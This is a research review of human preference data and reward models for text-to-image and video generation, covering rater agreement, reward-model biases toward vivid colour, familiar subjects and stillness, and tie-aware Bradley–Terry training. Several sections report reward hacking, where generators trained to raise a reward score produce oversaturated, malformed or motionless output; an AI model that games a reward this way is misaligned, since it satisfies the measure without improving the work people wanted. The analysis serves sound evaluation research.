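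The effect of HPSv2's bias depended on the generator. BrushNet's images were already vivid, and training with HPSv2 made them excessively bright and unnaturally colourful. FLUX.1 Fill's images were plainer, and training with HPSv2 improved them. GPT-4's scores for overall quality on one benchmark are consistent with this. BrushNet's score rose from 79.4 to 79.9 after training with HPSv2 and to 82.7 after training with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill's score rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore.

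This is what we would expect from the photograph experiments. If people like a little extra colour but dislike a lot, a reward model that always scores the more vivid image higher will match their preferences for plain images but not for vivid ones. Such a model can still do well on ordinary comparisons. On 500 inpainting pairs, HPSv2 matched volunteers' choices 82% of the time, compared with 80% for PickScore and 86% for GPT-4.

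### Why two models trained on human choices differ

Both reward models learned from human choices, so a general human liking for vivid colour can't explain both leanings. To look for the cause, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each training dataset and had GPT-4 score the winners and losers. In HPD v2, the winners scored 4.1 points higher on colour, 3.6 on composition and 1.4 on brightness. In Pick-a-Pic, no difference exceeded a quarter of a point.

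These figures fit well with HPSv2's tendency to score colourful images higher. They don't explain why PickScore would score muted images higher, because the winning images in Pick-a-Pic were about as colourful as the losing ones. Colour may have almost no effect on PickScore's ratings, which may seem to favour muted images only in comparison with HPSv2's.

Differences in the raters' tastes may explain why winners were more vivid in one dataset than in the other. HPD v2 relied on hired raters and Pick-a-Pic on app users, who may resemble the photographers in AVA more than the general public.

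The prompts may also matter. Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts, so someone who had asked for a gloomy cellar could have good reason to choose the darker image. When a prompt left many details unspecified, hired raters may have relied more on the image's overall look.

A third explanation is that the better generators may also produce more vivid images. HPD v2 compares images from several generators and real photographs, so the winners would then be more vivid on average even if raters ignored colour and chose them for their accurate hands and faces. The reward model could still learn to use colour as a sign of quality. Repeating the analysis on pairs made by a single generator would largely remove this effect.

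Architecture is the least likely cause of the two reward models' opposite leanings, because both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The details of fine-tuning could still matter.

To narrow this down, hired raters could judge a sample of Pick-a-Pic pairs. If they chose the more vivid image more often than the users had, the difference would come from the raters or from what they knew about the prompt, since the images would be the same.

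### Training a generator to raise the score

A small bias in a reward model can have large effects once a generator is trained to raise the model's score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with four rewards and tracked other scores during training. The rewards were HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the image; ORM, a model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO.

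Training on each reward mainly raised the scores most similar to it. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the two scores for matching the prompt. The scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used for training but lowered HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. None of the rewards consistently raised PickScore.

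HPSv2 led to images with striking backgrounds and oversaturated, unrealistic colours. The two prompt-matching rewards led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards led to structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Training the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPSv2 raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, as rated by GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. People in de Ridder's experiment also gave up some realism when they preferred unnaturally colourful photographs, but only up to a limit, and nothing in the training stopped the generator at that limit. Training on HPSv2 doesn't always reduce realism, since the smaller version of Janus-Pro started with much lower scores and improved on both.

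Hong and colleagues also assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible structural error. HPSv2 scored the intact image higher in 53% of the pairs, little better than guessing. ImageReward did so in 68%, and the aesthetic score in 42%. Raters may well notice such errors, but a reward model can learn to penalise them only if its training pairs contain enough examples and its image features are fine enough to represent them.

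Training an image generator with a reward model can also change the content and style of its pictures. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from about 800,000 comparisons in HPDv3 and used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore, which they didn't use in the training, rose with the reward at first but levelled off or fell late in training. By then the generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned, and it drifted toward an anime or illustrated style when the prompt didn't ask for realism.

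They noticed that the reward model tended to score images higher when they contained people, which would explain the extra figures. It also tended to score an attractive image that departed slightly from the prompt above a plainer one that followed it exactly. Neither observation shows that the raters wanted people in every scene, since images with people may have won more often in HPDv3 because they were better in other ways, just as vivid images may have in HPD v2. The evidence is selected examples from one training run, so it is unclear how common the extra figures were. Penalties that keep the generator close to its original version delayed these effects.

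### Raters who check the prompt

Raters can ignore an image's appeal when they know they should. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) paired a correct image of a less familiar subject with an incorrect image of a more familiar one. One prompt describes an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Other pairs showed objects, such as a golf cart and a car, or people who did or did not fit a social stereotype.

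Six raters judged 900 pairs and could declare a tie. They were told to check only what the prompt stated, such as number, colour and position, and not to prefer an image for being common, realistic or attractive. The majority chose the correct image in 91% of the animal pairs, 86% of the pairs showing people and 82% of the object pairs. Kappa between two raters averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.87. Some of the misses may be due to images that did not match their descriptions. The researchers used AI models to check for this, and in a separate sample of 900 images a human checker disagreed with the models' results on 14%.

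The reward models did far worse on the same pairs.

| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |

Guessing would give 50%, so PickScore and HPSv2 were consistently giving higher scores to the familiar subject, not just failing to detect the errors. Automatic measures found almost no difference in technical quality between the two sets of images, so sharpness or noise is an unlikely cause.

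The human raters behind the training data are probably not the main cause either. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP without any training on human preferences, did about as badly as the two reward models derived from CLIP. The preference for familiar subjects was therefore probably present before either reward model was trained on human choices. A prompt that says only "animal" may match a cat better than a cockroach in CLIP's representation.

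The study doesn't show how much the instructions helped, because no second group judged the same pairs by overall preference. Such a group might have chosen the cat more often, which would be reasonable if they were asked which picture they liked. The results do show that people can follow a narrow instruction even when a more appealing image is next to the correct one. A reward model trained on broad preferences has no such instruction to follow, since its score combines appeal and accuracy.

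### Averaging several reward models

If reward models are biased in different directions, averaging them should cancel part of the bias. Shen and colleagues ranked the 16 candidates with each of their nine reward models, then averaged the ranks rather than the scores because the models score on different scales. They used the candidates with the best and worst average ranks as the training pair.

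If HPSv2 ranks a very vivid image first of 16 and PickScore ranks it last, its average rank is 8.5, so it becomes neither the winner nor the loser. An image that both models rank third has an average rank of 3 and will probably win.

Averaging PickScore and HPSv2 nearly matched the better of the two on both generators, without anyone having to know in advance which generator's images were already vivid. GPT-4 gave BrushNet 82.2 after training with the average, 82.7 with PickScore alone and 79.9 with HPSv2 alone. FLUX.1 Fill got 84.6 with the average, 84.2 with PickScore and 84.7 with HPSv2.

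Averaging can't remove a bias that most of the models share. If eight of the nine reward models rank the vivid image first and one ranks it last, its average rank is about 2.7, which still beats an image that all nine rank third. Shen and colleagues saw signs of such a shared bias. As they added more training data selected by HPSv2, scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic model improved, while GPT-4's scores eventually fell. Checking HPSv2 against the other three reward models would not have revealed the problem.

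The 2026 extension suggests that the average itself was open to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the images. Yuan and colleagues compared the original method with CaPO, an existing method that also accounts for the gap between the winner and loser. On FLUX.1 Fill, eight of the nine reward models gave the original method's images higher scores, while GPT-4 preferred CaPO's.

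The researchers then built their own version. For each reward model, they calculated the share of other candidates that an image beats. They averaged these shares across the models and trained the generator to match the size of the gap between images. Seven of the nine reward models scored the original method higher on BrushNet, but six scored the new version higher on FLUX.1 Fill. GPT-4 scored the new version slightly higher on both, by 0.9 points on FLUX.1 Fill and 0.7 on BrushNet, though the BrushNet gain was smaller than the variation between repeated GPT-4 evaluations.

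The new version also amplified the reward models' shared biases. To offset this, the researchers gave more weight to CLIPScore and a similar model, both trained on images and captions rather than human preferences. This may reduce the bias toward vivid colour, but Roy and colleagues found that CLIPScore has its own strong bias toward familiar subjects.

Combining rewards also doesn't help with errors that none of them detects. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together, realism was 0.57, compared with 0.47 for HPSv2 alone, but the images still had oversaturated colours and malformed objects. Adding a reward designed to detect such errors raised realism to 0.65. The aesthetic score fell from 0.68 to 0.59, which the researchers attribute partly to less exaggerated colour.

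## Short generated videos: how the question format changes agreement

Published agreement on short generated videos ranges from below zero to above 0.9, and it differs widely even between two projects led by the same researchers. In one trial for *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), raters scored clips on five qualities, and kappa was below 0.1 for two of them. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported alphas of 0.78 to 0.92. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites the low kappas as evidence against rating scales and uses pass-or-fail questions instead. But the kappas were probably low because most clips in the sample got the same score, whereas *VideoScore2* deliberately mixed very bad clips with very good ones.

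### Low kappas in VideoScore, high alphas in VideoScore2

In *VideoScore*, 20 raters, mostly graduate students, scored clips of one to three seconds from 11 generators. They marked each clip bad, average or good on visual quality, temporal consistency (whether people and objects stay the same throughout), amount of movement, fit to the prompt, and factual consistency (whether the content fits common sense). They trained on scored examples first and had a checklist of errors for each criterion. Two trials measured their agreement.

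| | Same score, 30 clips | Kappa, 30 clips | Same score, 100 clips | Kappa, 100 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 73% | 0.37 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Temporal consistency | 71% | 0.41 | 70% | 0.56 |
| Amount of movement | 72% | 0.41 | 91% | 0.57 |
| Fit to the prompt | 68% | 0.49 | 57% | 0.13 |
| Factual consistency | 63% | 0.27 | 73% | −0.09 |

On visual quality and factual consistency, raters gave the same score more often in the second trial than in the first, yet kappa fell to about zero. This happens when raters give one answer most of the time. The published figures imply that raters would agree on visual quality by chance about 77% of the time in the second trial, up from 58% in the first. Chance agreement would reach 77% if about 87% of all scores were the same. These estimates are rough because they assume that the published rate is the share of rater pairs who agree, and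 the figures for temporal consistency don't quite fit that assumption.

A low kappa on 100 very similar clips is weak evidence about the raters, because careful raters would get one, and so would raters who gave nearly every clip the same score without watching. The result for fit to the prompt is more worrying, because raters gave the same score only 57% of the time, when chance alone would produce about 51%.

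Lian and colleagues attribute the low kappas to clips that fall between two scores. That may explain the low kappas for fit to the prompt, but for visual quality the lopsided scores are enough to explain the drop. He and colleagues went ahead with the full dataset after describing agreement as around 0.4 or 0.5. That description fits most of the first trial, but only two of the five qualities in the second.

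The 15 raters for *VideoScore2* also had checklists, scored examples and practice rounds with feedback, so training alone is unlikely to explain their much higher agreement. The choice of statistic doesn't explain it either, since the alphas in the second *VideoScore* trial were as low as the kappas. But the task also changed, with raters scoring three qualities instead of five, using a scale from 1 to 5, and writing a short comment for each score.

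The wide range of quality among the clips probably raised agreement the most, because large gaps in quality are easier to agree on, as with images. He et al. sorted more than 20 generators into four tiers, from early systems with blurry output to nearly photorealistic ones, and drew ten generators from across the tiers for each prompt. If alpha was calculated for an ordered scale, one-point disagreements also lowered it only a little.

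Each of the two *VideoScore2* trials had only 30 videos, so one video changes a percentage by more than three points. In the second trial, all raters scored fit to the prompt within one point of each other for 24 of the 30 videos, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. A trial of this size can show that trained raters are able to apply a guide consistently to a varied sample, but not that they still did so after thousands of videos or that they would agree about two clips of similar quality.

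The final scores in the *VideoScore2* dataset also depend partly on an AI model, Claude. The researchers gave Claude frames from each video and the raters' comments, but not their scores, and had it score the video. Where the two scores differed by two points, the final score was their average. If any score differed by three or more, Claude rescored the video up to three times, and the researchers discarded the video if the gap remained. In a check of 4,951 videos, Claude matched the human score exactly in 32% of cases and came within one point in 84%. The high alphas describe the raters' original scores, before this procedure changed some of them.

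### What training does to agreement and rankings

Researchers in this field rarely train their raters. For *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on video generation and found only eight that trained raters recruited by the laboratory, and only two that checked how well such raters agreed.

They then tested the effect of training on 2,000 pairs of clips from five generators. Five raters per group answered six questions about each pair. The untrained laboratory raters saw only the questions. The trained ones also read guidance that broke each question into two or three aspects, with a worked example for each. A third group, experienced crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, received the same training. The table shows alpha within each group. The crowd workers' values come from a pilot set of 200 pairs, so they are only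 roughly comparable with the others.

| | Laboratory raters, untrained | Laboratory raters, trained | Crowd workers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Temporal quality | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Motion quality | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Fit to the prompt | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Ethical robustness | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Overall preference | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Training raised agreement on every question and nearly doubled it on motion, but the laboratory raters' alphas all stayed below 0.35. This is another reason to doubt that training explains the alphas of 0.8 or 0.9 in *VideoScore2*. The laboratory raters chose between clips made from the same prompt, which gave them fewer easy cases than scoring a mixed set would have. The very low values for ethical robustness probably have a similar cause, since most pairs of clips about food or scenery don't differ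 ethically.

Gen2 came first on every question in every group of raters, but training changed the order of the other generators. On fit to the prompt, the untrained laboratory raters ranked VideoCrafter2 second and Latte fourth, while the trained ones ranked Latte second and VideoCrafter2 last. On overall preference, training moved VideoCrafter2 from third to last and Latte from last to third. The trained laboratory raters and the crowd workers ranked the generators in the same order on all six questions.

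Zhang and colleagues conclude that training makes laboratory raters about as good as crowd workers. But both groups had read the same guidance, so they could also have reached the same order by adopting the same definitions. The guidance on fit to the prompt covers the type and number of objects and the visual style, but not actions, so a rater who follows it closely might not penalise a clip in which the dog stands on the beach instead of running. Training reduced differences in how people understood the questions, but it is less clear whether the new order is closer to what viewers would think, because the study had no untrained crowd workers for comparison. Six of the twelve researchers also took part in the rating.

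The study also found that a ranking needs fewer votes when raters focus on closely matched generators. In another version of the procedure, raters skipped many comparisons between generators that were already far apart, mostly those involving Gen2. Each rater judged about 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000, and the generators ranked in the same order on every question. The remaining pairs are harder to judge, so agreement would probably fall even if raters worked just as carefully.

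### Choices and ratings from the same raters

Question formats are hard to compare across projects because the clips, raters and instructions all differ. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their 182,000 pairs, since the same people both chose between the clips and rated them. The clips lasted three to six seconds, short enough to replay several times, which is less practical with videos of a minute or more.

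Training a reward model on choices instead of ratings helped most with judging motion. Liu and colleagues tested a model of each kind on about 26,000 new pairs of videos from 12 generators. Excluding pairs that raters called a tie, the model trained on choices was right 73.5% of the time on motion, compared with 65.6% for the model trained on ratings. The figures were 77.1% and 73.6% on visual quality, and 71.6% and 71.0% on fit to the prompt.

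One possible reason is that raters can judge fit to the prompt without a second clip. If the prompt asks for two cats and the clip shows one, the error is obvious. Raters have no such standard for motion, so they may find it hard to say whether slightly stiff walking deserves a 3 or a 4, but they can easily see that it looks stiffer than the walking in the other clip.

On a second benchmark of clips about two seconds long, mostly from older generators, the two models were equally accurate, at 71%. Liu and colleagues used only the score for fit to the prompt there, because the older clips looked so different from the models' training data. The result therefore matches the near tie on fit to the prompt and doesn't contradict the advantage on motion.

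These figures measure how useful the labels are for training, not how often raters agree. Testing on choices can't fully explain the advantage on motion, because the same test showed almost no advantage on fit to the prompt.

### The Bradley–Terry model with ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie, so researchers who use it usually discard tied pairs. An extension by Rao and Kupper adds one number, θ (theta), which controls how readily raters declare a tie. For two clips with scores r_A and r_B:

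P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B))

P(B preferred) = e^(r_B) / (θe^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^(r_A)e^(r_B) / [(e^(r_A) + θe^(r_B))(θe^(r_A) + e^(r_B))]

If θ is 1, ties have zero probability and the formula becomes the ordinary model. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5. Two clips with equal scores then each win with probability 1 / (1 + 5), or 1/6, and tie with probability 2/3. The table shows how these probabilities change as the gap between the scores grows.

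| Score of A minus score of B | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues use the same formula to rank generators. They describe the logarithm of θ as the range within which raters can't tell two items apart. When θ is 5, this is a gap of about 1.6, at which A wins exactly half the time. They estimate θ from the votes, whereas Liu and colleagues chose a fixed value.

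Raters called about 59% of the test pairs a tie on motion, 47% on visual quality and 37% on fit to the prompt. These estimates come from the accuracy of a baseline in Liu and colleagues' study that gave clips random scores. When ties count, such a baseline does best by always answering "tie", so its accuracy is roughly the share of tied pairs.

The model trained without ties often gave clearly different scores to two clips that raters had judged equal. Training with ties moved those scores closer together. When the test included ties, this training raised accuracy from 52.3% to 60.5% on visual quality and from 59.4% to 64.6% on motion. Without it, the model was no more accurate on motion than answering "tie" every time. The two versions were about equally accurate on pairs with a clear winner, so the improvement came from recognising when raters saw no winner.

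The formula treats every tie as a sign that two clips are about equally good. But raters may also choose "tie" because both clips are terrible, because one has better faces and the other better hands, or because they want to move on quickly. The fixed θ also caps the probability of a tie at 67%, so if raters declare ties on a quality 59% of the time, the model has to give most pairs of clips similar scores on it. If some of those ties come from haste, the reward model learns to treat real differences as small.

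### Pass or fail

Lian and colleagues argue that both usual formats, pairwise comparison and the five-point scale, create noise. Raters who compare two similar clips must choose between them arbitrarily. Adding a tie option doesn't solve this, because raters then need a common standard for how similar two clips must be to count as tied. On a five-point scale, people disagree about the middle scores. Lian and colleagues therefore had raters judge one clip at a time as pass or fail on three criteria: whether people and objects were free of deformities, whether the movement obeyed physical laws, and whether the clip matched its prompt.

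Five raters labelled a sample of videos both by pass or fail and by comparison. Raw agreement was 77% for pass or fail and 55% for comparisons, while alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 and 0.35. The gap in raw agreement exaggerates the difference, because the published values imply a chance agreement of about 55% for pass or fail and 30% for comparisons. Chance agreement can't be lower than 33% with three possible answers, so the comparison task apparently offered more than three. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been between neighbouring answers such as "slightly better" and "much better".

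Alpha corrects for chance but not for the difficulty of the question. Wiles and colleagues had already found that raters of images agreed more on narrow questions about one image than on a choice between two. Raters can more easily agree that a clip shows a third leg than on which of two clips with normal legs has the more natural walk. The higher alpha is good evidence that raters can apply a pass mark fairly consistently, but a fair comparison of the formats would need questions of equal difficulty.

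To train a reward model, Lian and colleagues turned the labels back into pairs, counting any clip that passed as better than any clip that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. This makes use of prompts with only one clip, and 250,000 labelled clips can yield billions of pairs. But if clips of gymnasts fail more often than clips of landscapes, a reward model could learn to score landscapes higher regardless of how well they were generated. Pairing only clips from the same prompt prevents this. Reward models trained with the two methods had almost the same accuracy, about 77% on clips like those in the training data and 79% on clips from other generators. If many of the test pairs also mixed prompts, however, a model could have scored well partly by favouring easier prompts.

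Lian and colleagues also paired passing clips with each other and trained the reward model to give them similar scores. Otherwise, the model might score some passing clips far above the rest because of an irrelevant feature, which a generator would learn to exaggerate. The final training set had 350,000 pairs with one passing and one failing clip, and 150,000 pairs with two passing clips.

On deformities and physics, Lian and colleagues' reward model was right 80% of the time on clips from other generators, compared with 72% for the model by Liu and colleagues. On fit to the prompt, it scored 60%, about the same as an older rival. The test labels were pass-or-fail answers to the same questions used to train Lian and colleagues' model, while the rivals had been trained on other definitions of quality. Lian and colleagues also didn't train their own model on comparisons by the same raters,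 so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from the question format.

They then used the reward model to train the generator HunyuanVideo. An automatic score for how realistically it shows people rose from 0.843 to 0.869 with ordinary pairs, and to 0.900 when the pairs of passing clips were included. Most of the second gain came from people keeping the same identity throughout the clip, a score that rose from 0.786 to 0.860. The anatomy score barely changed, from 0.915 to 0.916. Making good clips score alike seems to have helped, but the evidence comes from automatic measures, not viewers.

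### Ambiguity behind a pass mark

Borderline cases remain when raters pass or fail each clip. Raters still have to decide how odd a hand must look before the clip fails, and with 77% agreement, they often decide differently. If each clip has a right answer and raters err independently, each label is right about 87% of the time. If one rater labels each clip, then among pairs of a pass and a fail, about 68% really consist of a good clip and a bad one. In fewer than 2%, the bad clip passed and the good one failed. The other 30% consist of two good clips or two bad ones. These pairs bring back the problem of comparing similar clips, except that one clip now looks like a clear winner. In practice these clips would mostly lie close to the pass mark, where a wrong label does less harm than the percentage suggests.

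Pass-or-fail labels also miss many differences between clips. The agreement figures imply that one of the two labels made up about two thirds of the answers, so two clips drawn at random would get different labels about 45% of the time. The other pairs get the same label, so they can't be ranked. This gets worse as generators improve. If 95% of clips pass, fewer than one random pair in ten gets different labels, and the reward model learns almost nothing about which good clips people prefer.

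Lian and colleagues accept that a pass can hide differences in quality, and they advise against treating two passing clips as tied unless any remaining difference is negligible. Whether this matters depends on the criterion. If the criterion is that a person has two arms, two clips that pass may really be equal on that point. Fit to the prompt is more a matter of degree, because a clip can show the requested dog and beach but miss the requested sunset.

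They already apply similar reasoning to failing clips, whose flaws can range from a slightly bent finger to a melted face. When they added 150,000 pairs of failing clips as ties, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.8% and the score for showing people realistically fell from 0.900 to 0.870. This fits their view that failures differ in severity, though they changed the training formula at the same time.

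Researchers could measure how much information pass/fail ratings lose by taking pairs in which both clips passed and asking several new raters which clip is better on the same criterion. If the raters split about evenly on nearly every pair, treating the clips as equal loses little. If most raters pick the same clip, the pass/fail format gets its higher agreement partly by leaving out a difference that people can see.

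## Motion in video: a preference of raters or an error of reward models

Training a video generator on human choices, or on a reward model's scores, often reduces the movement in its clips. Raters may prefer calm clips, or reward models may score stillness higher than people would. Two studies seem to disagree about the cause. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of motion to raters, saying that they favour clean, slow clips over lively ones with visible faults. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that raters almost always rejected clips with suppressed motion, while some automatic scores almost always ranked such clips first.

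Both findings can be true if raters were avoiding faults and reward models learned to favour still clips because those have fewer faults. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, but neither study measured whether people prefer a still clip to a lively one that has no more faults.

### Training on raters' choices

Wu and colleagues generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts, which they had selected for meaningful movement. Two raters judged each pair and a reviewer corrected mistakes. About 10,000 pairs had a winner, and the rest were ties. The researchers then trained the generator on the winners and losers with direct preference optimisation.

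On VBench, an automatic benchmark, the score for the amount of movement dropped from 84.2 to 80.3 on one set of prompts and from 83.7 to 72.6 on another. A second automatic measure of movement also fell on both sets, while the scores for visual quality and consistency rose. In one example, training repaired a dancer's deformed limbs but left the dancer almost motionless.

These drops were measured, but the researchers' explanation for them comes from their own observation. They noticed that their generator's slow clips were usually clean, that its lively clips often had distorted limbs or flicker, and that raters tended to choose the clean ones. They do not report how often the slower clip won.

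The instructions may have contributed. They told raters to consider fit to the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time, but not the amount of movement, which counted only to the extent that the prompt asked for it. A rater who followed them carefully could choose a clean clip of a dancer who barely moves over a lively one with an unnaturally bent arm, without preferring stillness.

### A frozen frame against the original clip

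Wu and colleagues also tested whether reward models score still video higher. They made a frozen version of each of 10,000 generated clips by repeating a single frame for the clip's full length, then compared the two versions' scores.

The two reward models they tested gave opposite results. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built VisionReward from 64 yes-or-no questions about a clip, with weights fitted to people's overall preferences. It scored the frozen version higher in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame was copied. Liu and colleagues trained VideoReward on separate judgments of visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. It scored the frozen version higher in only 18% to 20% of cases.

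Wu and colleagues suggest that VisionReward inherited a bias from the overall preferences used to fit its weights, whereas VideoReward averages its three scores. They therefore recommend training reward models on separate qualities, though they call their analysis preliminary. No human raters compared the frozen clips with the originals, so the test is evidence only about the reward models.

### Repeating frames in edited videos

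Li and colleagues studied video editing, in which a model changes a video according to an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walker's jacket, the walker should still be walking in the edited video.

They made three altered versions of each edited clip, all of the original length. In one, they kept every second frame and showed it twice. In another, they kept every fourth frame and showed it four times. In the third, they repeated the first frame throughout. They then scored all four versions of 120 clips from eight editing models.

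| Average score | Original | Frames shown twice | Frames shown four times | Frozen | An altered version ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, fit to the prompt | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoScore, overall | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |

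Three of the four versions are altered, so random scores would put an altered version first 75% of the time. The overall results for VideoReward and VideoScore are close to that. VideoReward's motion score put an altered version first 98% of the time, which is a clear preference for the altered versions. A composite of common automatic measures did so 97% of the time, but this fell to 62% when the researchers removed its measure of consistency between frames.

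The table also gives reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' advice. VideoReward does score qualities separately, but its motion score is the one that favours stillness most, while its score for fit to the prompt favours movement. This may be why VideoReward did well in the frozen-frame test, where the prompts called for movement and a frozen clip clearly failed to match them. On the edited videos, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and VideoReward's overall score favoured the frozen version in 57% of pairs.

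Li and colleagues then asked 25 people to compare original videos with altered versions, using 30 source videos and five raters per pair. The clips played side by side in a loop, and raters had to watch for at least five seconds. They chose the original in 96% of votes over a version that showed each frame twice, and in 98% over one that showed each frame four times. These figures exclude votes of "about the same", but the published margins of error suggest there were few.

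VideoReward's motion score matched the majority choice of raters on only 20% of the pairs with frames shown twice and 10% of those with frames shown four times, so the reward model fails to reproduce human judgment on these clips.

### What happens when a generator is trained on such scores

Li and colleagues also trained an editing model, UniVideo, to raise the composite score. Movement fell by 28% on average, and by 61% in clips that had real movement to begin with. An automatic measure of how well the clips matched the text improved, so the scores alone would have suggested progress. The 61% figure probably comes from only six clips, judging by the significance test the researchers report for this group.

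The effect depended on the generator and the reward. When the researchers trained another generator, CogVideoX-2b, on the same composite reward, movement rose by 19%. It fell by 42% with a reward based on VideoScore and by 88% with one based on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Picking the highest-scoring of several outputs, without training the generator on the reward, caused no comparable loss of movement. They did not train a generator on VideoReward's motion score, so its effect in training is unknown.

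Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained a text-to-video generator on a fixed reward model and also saw a large loss of movement. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while the movement score fell from 68 to 28. The paper gives two different movement scores for step 500, 54 and 67, so the timing of the fall is less certain.

Su and colleagues offer another cause. As training changes the generator, its clips become unlike those the reward model learned from, and the scores stop reflecting quality. By step 500, the reward model scored generated clips at 0.75 and real ones at 0.55.

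This drift can explain why the scores became unreliable, but not why the generator moved toward stillness in particular. In another run, the researchers kept updating the reward model on the generator's latest clips. Movement first rose to 84, then fell to 17 within 100 steps. A steady bias toward stillness would not produce that initial rise, so instability in training probably also matters. Their final method, which also ties the generator to real videos, reached 87.

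### Stillness as a sign of few faults

Raters who like movement can still produce labels that favour stillness. For example, suppose each pair has one lively clip and one calm clip, and a visible fault appears in 60% of lively clips and 20% of calm ones, independently. If only one clip has a fault, raters choose the other. Otherwise, they choose the lively clip 70% of the time.

The calm clip wins 61% of these pairs, because in 48% of them it is the only clean one. A reward model that detects movement more easily than bent fingers can learn to add points for stillness. Repeating frames of a clip suppresses its motion but leaves any bent fingers much the same. Raters then have no reason to choose the stiller version, but the reward model still gives it extra points.

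The weights in VisionReward fit this account. Apart from how well the video matches the prompt, the question with the most weight (0.44) is whether movement looks completely realistic. Stable picture quality and objects that keep their shape also add points. All four questions about how much objects move have a weight of zero, and two about camera movement add a little, so VisionReward doesn't penalize movement itself. A frozen clip can still score well because nothing in it flickers or changes shape.

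People's preferences correlated only weakly with the answers about object movement (−0.01 to −0.08), compared with 0.34 for realistic movement and 0.31 for stable picture quality. However, Xu and colleagues set any negative weight to zero, which could hide a mild dislike of movement. The answers also came from an AI model that correctly judged whether objects were static only about two thirds of the time, and such errors weaken any correlation.

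The zero weights also matter when VisionReward is used to train a video model. When Xu and colleagues trained CogVideoX-5B, they tried using only pairs in which the winner scored at least as high as the loser on every dimension, including movement. The movement score still fell from 0.053 to 0.042, compared with a fall to 0.034 without this restriction. Under the published weights, the movement score depends only on camera movement, so the restriction did nothing to stop people and objects from moving less.

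Video generators can also lose motion when no rater has judged motion. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) describes training a video generator with ImageReward, which learned from human comparisons of still images. Applying ImageReward to randomly chosen frames reduced movement by more than 10 percentage points.

Automatic measures can have the same effect. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) found that automatic quality scores fell as movement increased, so a generator could score higher by producing videos with less movement. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that movement fell from 42.5 to 32.6 when the generator VideoCrafter2 was trained on pairs ranked by an automatic score.

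Raters' preference for calm clips is therefore not needed to explain the loss of motion, but these results don't rule out that it contributes.

### What repeated frames leave open

Repeating frames makes a video stutter. In a clip that runs at 24 frames per second, showing each frame twice leaves 12 different frames per second, and showing each four times leaves 6. But a person walking across the room still covers the same distance in the same time. Raters who chose the original preferred smoother movement, which is different from preferring more movement.

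The raters also never saw the frozen clips. Li and colleagues made another version, scored only by the reward models, that slowed the motion to a fifth of its speed and filled the gaps by blending neighbouring frames. VideoReward's motion score favoured this slow version in 89% of pairs. That could be another error or match what many people would choose. Showing the slow version to raters would not be an ideal test, because blended frames can show faint double images.

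The question put to raters also limits the study. Raters judged which video carried out the editing instruction better, not which they would rather watch, so someone might find a slower clip more pleasant and still choose the original as the better edit.

Ratings of the original edited clips had a correlation of only −0.09 with the amount of movement, which could easily be chance, and 0.40 with how closely the movement matched the source video. Raters seem to have wanted movement that matched the source rather than as much movement as possible. But the clips differed in many other ways, so these correlations don't show what raters would choose if only the speed changed.

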